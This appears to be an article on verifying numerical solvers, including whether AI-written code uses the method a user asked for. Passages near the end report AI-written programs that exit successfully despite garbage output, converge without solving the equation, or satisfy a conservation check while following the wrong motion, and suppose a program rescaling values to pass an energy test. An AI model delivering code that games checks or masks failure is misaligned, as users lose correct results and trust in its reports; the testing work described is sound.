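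The chosen solution is usually a smooth function, because the formal order is derived from Taylor series, which depend on the function's derivatives. It should also make every term in the equation nonzero, which classical exact solutions often don't. In Couette flow, where one of two parallel plates moves, the velocity varies linearly between the plates, so its second derivative is zero and the diffusion term goes untested. Roache complains that some early accuracy claims for commercial flow codes relied on similar problems, in which the advection terms vanish. Using an upwind scheme instead of a central one for those terms would not have changed the results.

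A function can also be so simple that the numerical method reproduces it exactly. For u = 2 + x, the central and upwind formulas both give a slope of exactly 1 on any grid. This can happen with time-stepping methods too. In the cooling slab of the Crank-Nicolson example, forward Euler, backward Euler and Crank-Nicolson all reproduce (1 + t)x(1 − x) exactly, apart from rounding, so the tester has no error from which to calculate an order. Pang's function contains the factor ½ + t². That is adequate for his solver, which becomes backward Euler when the time derivative is an ordinary one, but Crank-Nicolson and BDF2 would both integrate a quadratic exactly. To tell those two apart, a tester would need at least a cubic, or an exponential.

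The terms should also be of similar size, or a large one will hide mistakes in a small one. With ν = 10⁻⁶ in the Burgers example, the diffusion term never exceeds 10⁻⁶. The grid would need about 600 intervals per unit length to reduce the central advection error to that size, and on coarser grids a completely wrong diffusion formula would hardly affect the measured order. Roy and colleagues avoided this by giving their test fluid a viscosity of 10 N·s/m², roughly half a million times that of air.

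Raising the viscosity can move the test away from the conditions the user cares about, though. Musah (2026), in *Inverted model selection in physics-informed neural networks*, verified a flow solver at ν = 1 because its iteration didn't converge at ν = 0.02, the value in the actual problem. He correctly points out that the order of his scheme doesn't depend on ν, but the order of the hybrid scheme does. This scheme, an old option in flow codes, uses central differences where uΔx/ν is below 2 and upwind differences where it is above. On a grid with Δx = 0.1, a velocity of 3 makes uΔx/ν equal to 0.3 at ν = 1 and 15 at ν = 0.02. A hybrid code could therefore pass the test as a central-difference code but use upwind differences on the actual problem.

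Finally, the function has to stay within the limits that the program enforces. The *MMS Procedure Overview* in the manual for MFiX, a code that simulates flows of gas and particles, warns against functions that trigger a program's built-in physical constraints. For example, a negative temperature would stop any program that uses the square root of temperature to calculate the speed of sound.

### Boundaries

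A correct solver can fail the test if the manufactured solution doesn't match its boundary conditions. Musah needed a reliable conventional solver to evaluate neural networks he had trained to satisfy flow equations on a disk. The solver sets the vorticity, the local spin of the fluid, to zero outside the disk. His manufactured solution was a smooth function multiplied by a power of 1 − r², where r is the distance from the centre. With the first power, the stream function is zero at the rim, as required, but the vorticity isn't. The observed order was −0.06, meaning the errors grew slightly as the grid became finer. Leaving out everything beyond r = 0.7 didn't help because the effect of the mismatch had spread through the whole solution.

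With the fourth power, the vorticity also falls smoothly to zero at the rim. On grids of 51, 81, 129 and 205 points per side, the error fell from 0.0274 to 0.0093, 0.0037 and 0.0014, and the observed order settled at 1.99. The solver used the same method in both tests, so a user who had run only the first test on AI-written code would have rejected a solver that was second order, as requested.

Supplying exact values at every boundary causes the opposite problem. It is the easiest way to set up a test and works well for checking the interior, but it bypasses the code's own boundary routines, so the test can't detect a mistake or substitution in them. To test a boundary routine, the tester has to choose a function that satisfies the condition the routine imposes. Choudhary, Roy and colleagues (2016), in *Code verification of boundary conditions for compressible and incompressible computational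 fluid dynamics*, do this by multiplying the varying part of the function by a power of an expression that is zero on the boundary. The first power fixes the function's value there, and the second also makes its slope zero.

The tests covered one boundary routine at a time, with exact values on all other sides. An inflow condition in the flow code Loci/CHEM failed the order test because it held the total enthalpy of the incoming gas constant instead of the total temperature. The routine imposed the wrong condition rather than approximating the right one poorly, and the code was second order after the routine was corrected.

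Choudhary and colleagues also warn that a simple boundary can hide errors, either because it is flat or because all the cells along it are hexahedral (brick-like). Their detailed evidence is about the cells. At a wall to which the fluid sticks, the code was second order when all the cells were hexahedral. When they mixed in tetrahedra and prisms, it failed the test for density and pressure, with the errors concentrated where different cell types met. Flat boundaries could plausibly hide errors too. On the plane x = 0, the direction perpendicular to the wall has no y or z component, so a mistake in the code for those components is multiplied by zero.

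The failure at the wall showed up in the maximum norm, which is the largest error anywhere on the grid. In the L2 norm, which averages the error over the whole grid, the code still looked close to second order. An averaged error could likewise hide a substituted boundary formula, at least on grids of practical size.

### Tests on working flow codes

Roy and colleagues applied the method to two codes for compressible flow: Premo, from Sandia National Laboratories, and Wind, which NASA, the US Air Force and Boeing maintained. Both combine Roe's upwind scheme, which estimates the waves passing between neighbouring cells, with MUSCL extrapolation, which uses the gradient in each cell to estimate the values at its faces. The extrapolation makes the scheme second order. Without it, the scheme would use only the central value of each cell and would be first order.

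The team chose sines and cosines for density, velocity and pressure and ran a supersonic case without viscosity on five grids, from 9 × 9 to 129 × 129 points. In both codes, each doubling of the resolution reduced the error by a factor of about four. On its finest grid, Premo's density was off by at most 0.014% at any point. A subsonic case with viscosity also approached second order in both codes, although Premo was too slow to run it on the finest grid.

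One coding mistake that the tests exposed effectively replaced the requested method with another. The codes can use a limiter, which reduces the gradients near shocks to prevent oscillations. When the user switched the limiter off, the mistake made the gradient in the MUSCL formula vanish. The program then ran first-order upwind even though its settings specified the second-order scheme, and the observed order dropped to one. In another case, an option for constant rotation had turned on by itself, which added extra terms to the equations and produced an error that didn't shrink as the grid spacing did.

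However, Roy and colleagues list temporal accuracy among the things they didn't verify. Both codes reached a steady state by stepping through an artificial time until the solution stopped changing, Premo with an explicit four-stage Runge-Kutta method and Wind with an implicit scheme. Once a run has settled, the time integrator no longer affects the answer, and the manufactured solutions didn't depend on time. A steady test therefore can't show whether a code uses the time integrator a user requested.

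The observed order of accuracy alone doesn't distinguish between the spatial schemes in SU2, an open-source flow code. SU2's *Method of Manufactured Solutions for Compressible Navier-Stokes* gives results for version 7.0.0 on grids of up to 257 × 257 points. The tests covered Roe's upwind scheme with and without a limiter, two ways of computing gradients, and the Jameson-Schmidt-Turkel scheme, which uses central differences with added damping. All of them approached second order, so a user who asked for Roe's scheme and received the central one would still see the expected order.

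Full refinement studies require a lot of computation in three dimensions. Veluri and colleagues describe variants that need less, because they shrink a single small grid around one or more points instead of refining a grid over the whole domain. These variants miss errors that travel in from other parts of the domain, so a code can pass them and still fail the full test.

### Isolating the time integrator

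A time-dependent manufactured solution can test the time integrator if the spatial error doesn't mask the time-stepping error. One way to remove the spatial error is to subtract runs on the same grid. Pang instead changed the source term, using the fact that a sine wave keeps its shape under second differences on an even grid. The exact second derivative of sin πx is −π² sin πx, while the difference formula gives −q sin πx, where q is slightly smaller than π². If the source contains q instead of π², the manufactured solution satisfies the spatial part of the discretized equations exactly, and only the time-stepping error remains.

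The time derivative in Pang's equation can have a fractional order, and the formal order of accuracy is theoretically 2 minus the order of the derivative. For derivatives of order 0.6, 0.75 and 1, the predicted orders of accuracy are 1.40, 1.25 and 1.00, and Pang observed 1.397, 1.249 and 0.999.

The same adjustment works on the cooling slab. Veluri and colleagues illustrate the method on the heat equation with a function that grows exponentially in time and is a sine in space. With all their constants set to 1, it is φ = eᵗ sin πx, and the source is

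$$s = (1 + \alpha \pi^2)\,e^t \sin \pi x.$$

With 20 grid intervals and α = 0.1, the spatial error at the peak is about 0.0024 at t = 1. Crank-Nicolson's time-stepping error with 80 steps is 0.000015, so halving the time step changes the total error by less than 1% and gives an observed order of about 0.01. Replacing π² = 9.870 in the source with q = 9.849 removes the spatial error. The table gives the remaining errors, calculated from each method's formula. BDF2 starts with the exact value at the end of the first step.

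| Method | Error, 80 steps | Error, 160 steps | Observed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward Euler | 7.40 × 10⁻³ | 3.70 × 10⁻³ | 1.00 |
| BDF2 | 6.06 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.53 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.99 |
| Crank-Nicolson | 1.54 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.85 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.00 |
| Crank-Nicolson, source from the old time level only | 1.46 × 10⁻² | 7.32 × 10⁻³ | 1.00 |

As with the decay equation, forward Euler gives itself away by its order, and BDF2 only by an error about four times Crank-Nicolson's.

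The last row is a false alarm. Crank-Nicolson averages the old and new time levels, and it must average the source the same way. If the tester adds the source only at the old level, which is correct for forward Euler, a correct Crank-Nicolson code becomes first order and its error is about twice forward Euler's. Anyone who adds a source term to a delivered program therefore has to know how the requested method handles the source.

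### What the test requires and what it misses

According to Roache, the method requires that a program either accept a source term or allow someone to add this feature. Many simulation programs have no use for a source term, and an AI asked to simulate a cooling slab would probably leave it out. Adding it usually takes a few lines if the source code is available, but it may be impossible for a compiled program or a web service.

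The source term also exposes programs that evaluate the known formula for the cooling slab instead of solving the equation numerically. Such a program has no time-stepping loop where a source could be added. If it takes the source as an input and ignores it, it will output the old decaying curve instead of the growing manufactured one.

A substitute method of lower order than the one requested fails the test if the manufactured solution is suitable and the tester refines the right step size. A substitute of the same order passes unless the tester also compares the size of the error with a prediction. Mousseau and colleagues make this comparison, but it is not part of the standard procedure.

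The usual functions are smooth, so the test can also miss a substitution that matters only at jumps. A user who simulates shock waves may ask for a shock-capturing scheme, which keeps jumps sharp without producing false oscillations around them. If the AI instead delivers plain second-order central differences, which oscillate badly at a shock, the test may not reveal the change, because both schemes can be second order on a smooth function, as the SU2 results suggest. Some limiters do produce a difference, because they treat the crest of a smooth wave as the edge of a jump and reduce the scheme to first order there. In the maximum norm, the requested scheme would then show an order below two and look worse than the central-difference substitute, which would show 2.00.

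Roache says that the method can handle discontinuities, but the standard advice is to avoid them. In the Burgers example, choosing a smooth function keeps shocks out of the test. Without viscosity or the source term, a wave that starts as 2 + sin x steepens as its fast crest catches up with the slower fluid ahead, and it forms a shock at t = 1. The source term cancels this steepening, so the manufactured wave keeps its sine shape throughout the run.

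## What have experiments with planted mistakes shown?

In theory, an order test catches coding mistakes that lower a method's order but misses those that leave it unchanged. Researchers have checked this by planting mistakes in working programs, so that they know what the tests should find. Most planted mistakes are single wrong lines or altered constants rather than whole substituted methods, but some change the error as a substitution would.

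### The blind tests at Sandia

Salari and Knupp included a set of blind tests in their report for Sandia National Laboratories. According to Roache, Salari had already written and verified a program for the Navier-Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid flow. It was a full working code for time-dependent flow, with compressible and incompressible fluids and many options. Knupp put mistakes into the program, and Salari then tested it with manufactured solutions.

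One of the 21 cases was a placebo, in which Knupp had changed nothing. In several others, the mistake was outside the solution itself, such as a wrong time step or an error in processing the results. Salari found all ten of the mistakes that would have affected accuracy, and several less serious ones. As theory predicts, he missed several mistakes that did not change the order of convergence.

Salari found all ten mistakes, but ten is a small sample. A test that caught only three in four such mistakes would still catch ten in a row about 6% of the time. Roache also contrasts the ten with mistakes that leave the order of convergence unchanged, so the experiment confirms that the test catches mistakes that change the order more than it measures a detection rate. The test should therefore catch a substitute method of lower order but miss one of the same order. It should also miss changes that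 affect only a run's efficiency or robustness, which Roy lists among the things that manufactured solutions generally can't test.

Of the planted mistakes, the wrong time step is the most similar to substituting a different numerical method. A program that always takes half the step the user sets has smaller errors but the same observed order, so the tester would notice the mistake only by predicting the size of the error.

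Salari also had advantages that the recipient of AI-written code lacks. He had written the program, knew its formal order and had seen it pass the same kind of test before Knupp changed it. A user can rely only on the order of the requested method and has no earlier working version.

### How tight should the tolerance be?

In mutation testing, a tool plants mistakes automatically. It makes hundreds or thousands of copies of a program, called mutants, changes one thing in each, and runs the same tests on all of them. In ordinary software, a test kills a mutant if the mutant's output differs from the correct output, and the mutants that no test kills show where the tests are weak. This exact comparison doesn't work for numerical code, because even a correct program gives only approximate results.

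Wu and Mitchell describe a 2009 experiment in which Hook and Kelly used a tolerance to detect mutants, which are copies of a program with planted mistakes. They treated the original program's output as correct and counted a mutant as detected if its output differed by more than the tolerance. A few tests with a tight tolerance detected more mutants than many tests with a loose one. Combining random test inputs with hand-designed ones worked best.

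Extra tests can't make up for a loose tolerance, as the cooling slab shows. In Recktenwald's run, forward Euler's peak temperature was 1.3% too low and Crank-Nicolson's was 0.1% too high. Forward Euler passes with a tolerance of 2%, and would pass again on any number of similar slabs, but it fails a single test with a tolerance of 0.5%.

However, Crank-Nicolson would also fail with a tolerance below 0.1%. Hook and Kelly did not have this problem because they compared the mutants with the original program, whose error was zero by definition. A tester who compares the code with an exact solution must know roughly how large the requested method's error should be before choosing a tolerance.

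### Methods that break when their constants change

Wu and Mitchell wanted a test that depended less on such thresholds. They observed that a high-order method is accurate because its constants make the low-order error terms cancel, so a mutation that changes one of these constants should bring those terms back.

Fourth-order Runge-Kutta, for example, uses its third slope to step to the end of the interval, where it evaluates a fourth. If a planted mistake makes it step only half as far, the error on the decay equation y′ = −y with ten steps rises nearly ten-thousandfold, from 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.2 × 10⁻³, and the observed order drops from about four to about one.

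Wu and Mitchell expected almost all mutants of a correct program to be less accurate than the original. A program that already contained a mistake would have less accuracy to lose, so more of its mutants should survive, meaning that they do as well as the program they were made from. The share of surviving mutants could then be used to measure correctness.

Wu and Mitchell planted mistakes in short Matlab programs for Simpson's rule, cubic splines (which draw smooth curves through given points) and fourth-order Runge-Kutta. A tool called MATmute deleted statements, reversed conditions, replaced constants and operators, and multiplied assigned values by a constant. It produced 184 altered versions, or mutants, for Simpson's rule, 677 for the spline and 531 for Runge-Kutta. Wu and Mitchell also wrote 40 faulty versions by hand, some modelled on students' mistakes. All 40 still converged, though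 not always at the right order. For each mutant, a statistical test counted how often its error was larger than the original program's.

Most mutants lost accuracy. Between 5% and 9% survived for the correct Simpson's program and well under 1% for the correct spline, and the exact cut-off in the statistical test made little difference. Because these rates differ so much between algorithms, no single pass mark would suit both. The survival rate also did not reliably separate correct programs from faulty ones. Of the nine faulty versions of Simpson's rule, three were about as fragile as the correct program, and two were more fragile, namely the versions from the first section with a smaller step and an extra fourth-order error.

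The idea helps little when the substitute method has the same order, because BDF2 depends on cancelling constants just as Crank-Nicolson does. The surviving mutants may be more useful. Wu and Mitchell found that these mutations had improved the accuracy by accident, typically by shrinking the step from h to 0.9h, h/2 or h². They suggest that an improvement with no such explanation would be strong evidence that the original was less accurate than intended.

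A lower-order substitute can produce this kind of improvement. The θ-method is forward Euler at θ = 0 and Crank-Nicolson at θ = 1/2, the best value. With ten steps on y′ = −y, moving θ by 0.1 in either direction from 1/2 makes the error more than ten times larger, whereas raising it from 0 to 0.1 reduces the error from 0.0192 to 0.0153. A user who expected Crank-Nicolson would have good reason to be suspicious of that reduction. This check requires a program that contains θ, though, and most forward Euler code doesn't.

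### Five mistakes that pass a mesh study

Salari and the team of Wu and Mitchell both had a known answer to test against. In *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, Dovelos (2026) examined the case where the tester has no known answer and relies on a mesh study, which compares a code's results on successively finer grids. The test problem comes from pulsed field ablation, a treatment that destroys small areas of heart tissue with electric pulses. A metal electrode 3 mm long touches the heart muscle, with blood above it, and the program calculates the electrical impedance between the electrode and a grounded boundary 50 mm away. The true value for this model is 93.95 ohms.

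Dovelos put five plausible one-line mistakes into a correct program, one at a time, and ran each version with grid spacings of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 mm. The observed orders in the table are calculated with the three-run formula from the ratios Dovelos reports between successive changes in the impedance. The last column gives the result of a separate check, the certificate.

| Mistake | Impedance in ohms | Observed order | Range proved by the certificate |
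|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.90 | 1.3 | 93.90 to 93.98 |
| Top boundary insulated instead of grounded | 94.16 | 1.3 | rejected |
| Voltage applied only to the electrode's bottom face | 390.9 | 1.7 | rejected |
| Conductivities of tissue and blood swapped | 136.7 | 1.2 | 88.62 to 93.98 |
| Weight for the cylindrical geometry missing | 0.393 | 1.8 | 40.34 to 93.98 |
| Factor 2π missing from the current | 590.0 | 1.3 | 93.90 to 93.98 |

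All five faulty versions converge smoothly, so they pass the mesh study. The clearest example is the last version, which leaves 2π out of the current and so multiplies the impedance by 2π on every grid. The differences between grids are also 2π times larger, but this factor cancels in the three-run formula, so the order is the same as for the correct program. A mesh study can't detect a mistake that multiplies all results by the same constant.

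Comparison with the known value would expose all five mistakes, because the error would level off instead of shrinking to zero. With the insulated top boundary, the error would level off at only about 0.2% of the impedance, so a tester who checked only that the answer was within 1% would miss the mistake. A test with a manufactured solution might miss the lost factor of 2π if it compares only electric potentials, because the program calculates the current after it has found the potential. To catch that mistake, the tester has to check the quantity that the user will read off.

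None of the orders in the table reaches two, because the solution isn't smooth. If it were, the impedance should converge at second order with this program's elements. Near the junction of the electrode and its insulating shaft, the potential varies like the square root of the distance from the junction, so its slope there is infinite and the order drops. A tester who required second order would have failed the correct program along with the others, and the version that came closest to two gives an impedance about 240 times too small.

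Such a problem can also make a lower-order substitute hard to detect. Dovelos ran FEniCSx, a widely used finite-element package, with quadratic elements, which should give fourth order for the impedance on a smooth problem. Without extra refinement near the electrode's corners, the observed order was 1.09. The correct program in the table, which uses simpler elements, gives 1.3 on different grids. A user who asked for quadratic elements could therefore receive the simpler ones and see nothing unusual in the observed order. The difference should be visible on a grid whose cells shrink sharply towards the corners. With cubic elements and cells as small as a nanometre, FEniCSx reached an observed order of 4.8.

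The FEniCSx run without extra refinement also gave a misleading error band. Engineers usually calculate the band by multiplying the estimated error by a safety factor. The band calculated with a factor of 1.25 missed the true impedance by 0.0004 ohms, but the one calculated with the more cautious factor of 3 contained it. Dovelos points out that Roache reserves 1.25 for cases where the observed order matches the formal order. A user who doesn't know which method the code uses can't make that comparison safely.

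### How the certificate works

The certificate consists of two fields: an electric potential that has the required values on the electrode and the ground, and a current that conserves charge exactly. Neither field has to be the true solution. A separate checking program uses the potential to calculate a lower bound on the impedance and the current to calculate an upper bound.

The lower bound works because the true potential dissipates less power than any other potential with the same boundary values. For example, if resistors of 1 and 3 ohms are in series with 1 volt across the pair, guessing that half the voltage drops across each gives a power of 0.25 + 0.083 = 0.333 watts, which corresponds to a resistance of 3 ohms. The true value is 4 ohms, and any other wrong guess would also give a resistance that is too low.

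The upper bound follows from the fact that the true current dissipates less power than any other charge-conserving current with the same total. If the same resistors are in parallel and carry a total of 1 ampere, guessing an equal split gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 watt, so the upper bound is 1 ohm. The true resistance is 0.75 ohms. Better guesses narrow the range between the two bounds, which can be calculated without knowing the exact answer.

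Dovelos's checker reads the certificate and a written specification of the geometry, conductivities and boundary conditions, but never the solver's code. It first tests whether the two fields meet their conditions exactly. The first two faulty programs failed this test because their potentials had the wrong boundary values. The checker then calculates the bounds, using arithmetic that tracks rounding error. The other three programs reported impedances outside the proven range.

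Most solvers, including these, calculate only the potential. Dovelos therefore uses another program, the adapter, to find a suitable current, which takes about as long as solving the original problem. Users don't have to trust the adapter, because the checker tests its current too. But the upper bound then depends on the adapter rather than on the solver under test. Even a potential that is zero everywhere except at the boundary gets an upper bound that agrees with the true impedance to four decimals. The adapter's bound refuted two of the five faulty programs, which reported 136.7 and 590.0 ohms, so much of the evidence against the faulty programs came from what was effectively a second solution of the problem.

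The method also relies on the equation being linear, steady and elliptic. Elliptic equations describe states of balance, such as a constant flow of current or heat, in which conditions at every boundary affect every point inside. The method therefore doesn't apply to the cooling slab, whose temperature changes with time, or to any question about a time integrator.

### Three solvers written by AI

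Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, wrote the correct program that Dovelos sabotaged. It produced the 88 lines from the specification in a fresh session, with instructions not to use tools. The original program gave 93.8997 ohms, which the certificate proved correct to within 0.1%. Qwen 3.8, an open model with 27 billion parameters, wrote two more programs while running on a local machine with its reasoning mode off. All three programs had to determine which grid points lay on the boundaries themselves.

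One 542-line Qwen program set up a system of equations with no unique solution and filled its output with "not a number" values. It still ended with exit code 0, which indicates a successful run, so an automated pipeline that checked only the exit code would have counted the run as complete.

The other Qwen program, at 814 lines, never solved the equation. It set the correct values on the boundaries but left them out of the right-hand side of the linear system, so the potential was zero at every other point. The whole voltage dropped within the single layer of cells next to the electrode. The reported impedance was about 0.00006 ohms, too small by a factor of 1.5 million. That is roughly the resistance of a layer one nanometre thick for an electrode of this size, so the result in effect reflected the program's grid.

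Its results still converged, at an observed order of 1.2, close to the correct program's 1.3. The mesh study also gave an error band, from 0.000055 to 0.000071 ohms. Anyone who knew roughly what impedance to expect would have rejected the answer, but the same check would have missed four of the five planted mistakes.

The certificate was less conclusive for this program than for those mistakes. The potential had the right boundary values, so the checker accepted it and calculated a range from 0.000063 to 93.98 ohms. The reported impedance was consistent with that range, but the range was far too wide to support it, so Dovelos classes the result as unsupported rather than refuted.

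Dovelos also notes that a manufactured solution would have exposed the program's fault, but the solution would have to be nonzero on at least part of the boundary. If it is zero along the whole boundary, as sin πx is at both ends of the slab, there is nothing to move to the right-hand side and the faulty program gives the correct answer.

Dovelos calls the three AI-written programs and five planted mistakes a case study, too few for statistics. The results also can't be used to compare the two models, because Dovelos ran them differently. The checker, the adapter and Dovelos's own solver share the code that decides which points lie on the boundary, so a mistake there would affect all three.

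Even with so few programs, the experiment shows that convergence towards a code's own limit is much weaker evidence of correctness than convergence towards a known answer at the right order. All seven programs that ran converged towards their own limits, but only one was correct. A mesh study can still reveal a lower-order substitute on a smooth problem, but the user first needs other evidence that the program is solving the right problem.

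The certificate provides that evidence without identifying the method. Dovelos's specification left the choice of method open, so the AI systems had no requested method to replace. If it had named one, a correct program that used another could still have been certified. A wide range could come from a lower-order substitute, but it could also come from a poor grid. On grids refined to a nanometre at the electrode's corners, FEniCSx's range was about 0.0004 ohms wide with quadratic elements and 0.000004 with cubic ones. Refining the quadratic grid only to a micrometre widened its range to 0.14 ohms, a bigger change than the one between the two kinds of element.

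## What do benchmark problems with exact solutions add?

Dovelos's certificate doesn't identify the method that produced an answer, but a tester can do so by choosing a problem on which the requested method behaves in a way that its likely substitute can't reproduce. Many such benchmark problems have simple exact solutions and need no added source term, so they also work on programs whose code the tester can't change. Testers often choose a large step or a long run, because methods differ most where at least one of them goes wrong.

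### Steps that are too large

On the decay equation y′ = −ky, each forward Euler step multiplies y by 1 − hk. The exact solution always shrinks, but once hk exceeds 2 the factor is below −1, so the computed values alternate in sign and grow. The factor for classical fourth-order Runge-Kutta exceeds 1 once hk passes about 2.79. Backward Euler divides y by 1 + hk, so y shrinks at any step size. The table gives the absolute value of y after ten steps from y = 1. BDF2 again uses the exact value for the end of the first step.

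| Method | hk = 2.5 | hk = 3 | hk = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward Euler | 58 | 1,024 | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Runge-Kutta | 0.013 | 24 | 10⁶⁶ |
| Backward Euler | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 9 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Crank-Nicolson | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.67 |
| BDF2 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 9 × 10⁻¹³ |

At hk = 3, solutions from the explicit methods grow and those from the implicit methods decay, so one run is enough to tell the two groups apart. At hk = 2.5, the forward Euler solution grows while the Runge-Kutta solution still decays.

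The last column distinguishes Crank-Nicolson from BDF2, which the order test can't do because both methods have the same order. At this large step size, Crank-Nicolson multiplies y by −49/51, so its result changes sign and shrinks by only 4% at each step, while the exact solution and the results of backward Euler and BDF2 fall to nearly zero. The requested method therefore gives by far the worst answer of the three implicit methods, and a test of accuracy alone would favor either substitute. The tester should look for the alternating signs and slow decay that Crank-Nicolson produces.

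The test can miss an explicit method if the program calls a library routine that chooses its own step sizes. The routine shortens its steps until the result is stable, so the output decays as it would with an implicit method. The running time can still reveal the difference. For k = 1,000 and a run to t = 1, the Dormand-Prince routine needs about 300 steps to stay stable, and twice as many if k doubles, even though the solution is almost zero for most of the run. Equations that force explicit methods to take such short steps are called stiff. *SciML Agents* (2025), a paper on language models that write solvers, compared explicit and implicit solvers on this equation by running time as well as error. It also reports that GPT-4.1 sometimes judged stiffness by superficial pattern matching, which could lead an AI to pick the wrong type of solver.

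### Energy after a thousand steps

A mass on a frictionless spring swings for ever with constant energy. Its equation is x″ = −ω²x, where ω sets the frequency. A user who simulates planets or molecules may ask for the leapfrog method, also called Störmer-Verlet, because it keeps the energy nearly constant over long runs. The method updates the velocity v by half a step, the position x by a full step and the velocity by another half:

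$$v_{n+1/2} = v_n - \frac{h\omega^2}{2}x_n, \qquad x_{n+1} = x_n + h\,v_{n+1/2}, \qquad v_{n+1} = v_{n+1/2} - \frac{h\omega^2}{2}x_{n+1}.$$

Heun's method is also second order. Each step multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωh)⁴/4. With ωh = 0.1, the energy grows by only 0.0025% per step, but by 2.5% after 1,000 steps and 28% after 10,000.

Leapfrog doesn't conserve the energy exactly either, even for this simple oscillator, as *Important Aspects of Geometric Numerical Integration* points out. It does exactly conserve a slightly different quantity,

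$$v^2 + \omega^2\left(1 - \frac{\omega^2h^2}{4}\right)x^2,$$

so the true energy can't drift far. If the mass starts at rest with ωh = 0.1, the energy dips by up to 0.25% during each swing and then recovers, however long the run.

The next table compares five methods after 1,000 steps, or about 16 swings. The phase error is how far, in radians, the computed swing is ahead of or behind the exact one. A full swing is 6.28 radians.

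| Method | Change in energy | Phase error |
|---|---|---|
| Forward Euler | 21,000 times larger | 0.33 behind |
| Heun | 2.5% higher | 0.17 ahead |
| Leapfrog | at most 0.25% lower | 0.042 ahead |
| Crank-Nicolson | none | 0.083 behind |
| Runge-Kutta | 0.0014% lower | 0.00008 behind |

Crank-Nicolson conserves this oscillator's energy exactly, apart from rounding, so a perfectly flat energy curve is evidence against leapfrog. Runge-Kutta is harder to rule out by drift alone, because at this step size it would take about 180,000 steps to lose as much energy as leapfrog loses and regains in every swing. A larger step makes Runge-Kutta's loss visible much sooner. With ωh = 1, Runge-Kutta loses 1.2% of the energy at each step and has almost none left after 1,000 steps, while leapfrog's energy stays between 75% and 100% of its starting value.

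### Constant energy with the wrong motion

A conservation check needs no exact solution, so it is useful for problems that have none. But it can't detect phase error in the oscillator, because the energy doesn't depend on where the mass is in its swing. Leapfrog's phase error grows steadily, by 0.042 radians per 1,000 steps. After about 75,000 steps, or 1,200 swings, the computed mass is on the opposite side from where the exact solution puts it, yet the energy is still within 0.25% of the correct value. This is consistent with *Geometric numerical integration illustrated by the Stoermer-Verlet method* (Hairer, Lubich and Wanner, 2003), which describes the combination of long-time energy conservation and linear error growth.

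Rushdi's *When LLMs Solve ODEs*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports the same blind spot when six language models produced numerical solutions themselves. The paper compares two checks that need no exact solution. The first, the conservation residual, measures how much a quantity that should be conserved changes. It caught solutions that diverged badly but missed drift in phase. A solution can also satisfy it trivially. In the spring example, a mass that never leaves its starting point has constant energy.

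The second check, step consistency, tests whether the computed values satisfy the differential equation from one step to the next. The motionless mass would fail at once, because the spring should be accelerating it. Within each model's results, this check ranked the solutions by true error fairly well, with rank correlations from 0.77 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

Rushdi also reports that telling the models to preserve conserved quantities led some to produce solutions that did so but followed the wrong motion. Similarly, a program could use Heun's method and rescale the velocity after every step to restore the energy, and it would then pass the energy test that would otherwise have exposed it. A user who wants to test for leapfrog this way should probably not mention energy in the request.

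Predictions can conserve a quantity even when no numerical method produced them. The total heat in an insulated rod, for example, stays constant. In *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025), the language model Llama-3.1-8B continued a series of temperatures in such a rod, and its predictions conserved the heat substantially better than finite-difference solvers on coarse grids.

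A tester who is looking for a particular method can replace the differential equation in Rushdi's second check with that method's own formula. Leapfrog positions satisfy

$$x_{n+1} - 2x_n + x_{n-1} = -\omega^2h^2x_n$$

at every step, apart from rounding. With ωh = 0.1, the two sides differ by up to about 0.000025 of the amplitude for Heun's positions, and by up to 0.000008 for the exact solution. Even a perfect answer therefore fails a test for leapfrog. The check works only if the program prints the position after every step with enough digits, and many programs print a handful of rounded values.

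### The smearing of a square pulse

The exact solution of uₜ + auₓ = 0 is the starting profile moving to the right at speed a without changing shape. A square pulse, which is 1 over a short stretch and 0 elsewhere, shows clearly how a method treats sharp edges.

Suppose the user asked for the Lax-Wendroff method, a second-order scheme based on central differences, and received first-order upwind differences with forward Euler time steps. The behaviour of both depends on the Courant number c = aΔt/Δx, the number of grid cells that the pulse crosses in one time step. In the Burgers example, the upwind formula added an artificial viscosity proportional to half the grid spacing. The forward Euler time steps cancel part of it, which leaves an artificial diffusion of

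$$D = \frac{a\,\Delta x\,(1 - c)}{2}.$$

This diffusion lowers the centre of a pulse of width w from 1 to about

$$\operatorname{erf}\left(\frac{w}{4\sqrt{Dt}}\right),$$

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1. With a = 1, Δx = 0.01 and c = 0.5, D is 0.0025. By t = 1 a pulse of width 0.2 has lost 16% of its height, and each edge, measured from 10% to 90% of the jump, has spread over about 18 cells.

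Lax-Wendroff has no such diffusion, but its values overshoot. With c = 0.5, the cell just behind the front edge reaches 1.125 after one step, and ripples follow. Upwind can't produce a value above 1, because each new value is a weighted average of two old ones. A smooth rounded pulse therefore rules out plain Lax-Wendroff, even though it looks better than the rippled pulse Lax-Wendroff produces.

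The tester should avoid c = 1, where D is zero and both methods move the pulse exactly one cell per step. Even at c = 0.9 the upwind pulse loses only 0.2% of its height. Smaller time steps increase the smearing, and at c = 0.1 the height drops to 0.71. Users expect smaller steps to improve the result, so this reversal is a useful sign that the code combines upwind differences with forward Euler. With a more accurate time integrator, such as Runge-Kutta, the upwind D stays at about aΔx/2 and the height is about 0.68 at any small time step.

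### Why the order drops at a jump

The size of the smearing is informative, but the rate at which it decreases is less informative than it would be on a smooth problem. The width of each smeared edge is proportional to √(Dt), and D is proportional to Δx. Halving the grid spacing therefore reduces the width and the average error by a factor of only 1.41, so the observed order is 1/2 for a method whose formal order is 1. Sabac (1997) cites a proof by Tang and Teng that the same rate holds for all monotone finite-difference schemes on a linear equation. Monotone schemes, such as upwind, never create new peaks or troughs.

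Banks, Aslam and Rider (2008), in *On sub-linear convergence for linearly degenerate waves in capturing schemes*, extend this to methods of higher order. The leading error of a method of order p acts like an extra term in the equation that contains Δxᵖ and a derivative of order p + 1. If this term spreads a jump over a width δ in time t, dimensional analysis gives

$$\delta^{\,p+1} \propto \Delta x^p\,t, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \propto \Delta x^{\,p/(p+1)}.$$

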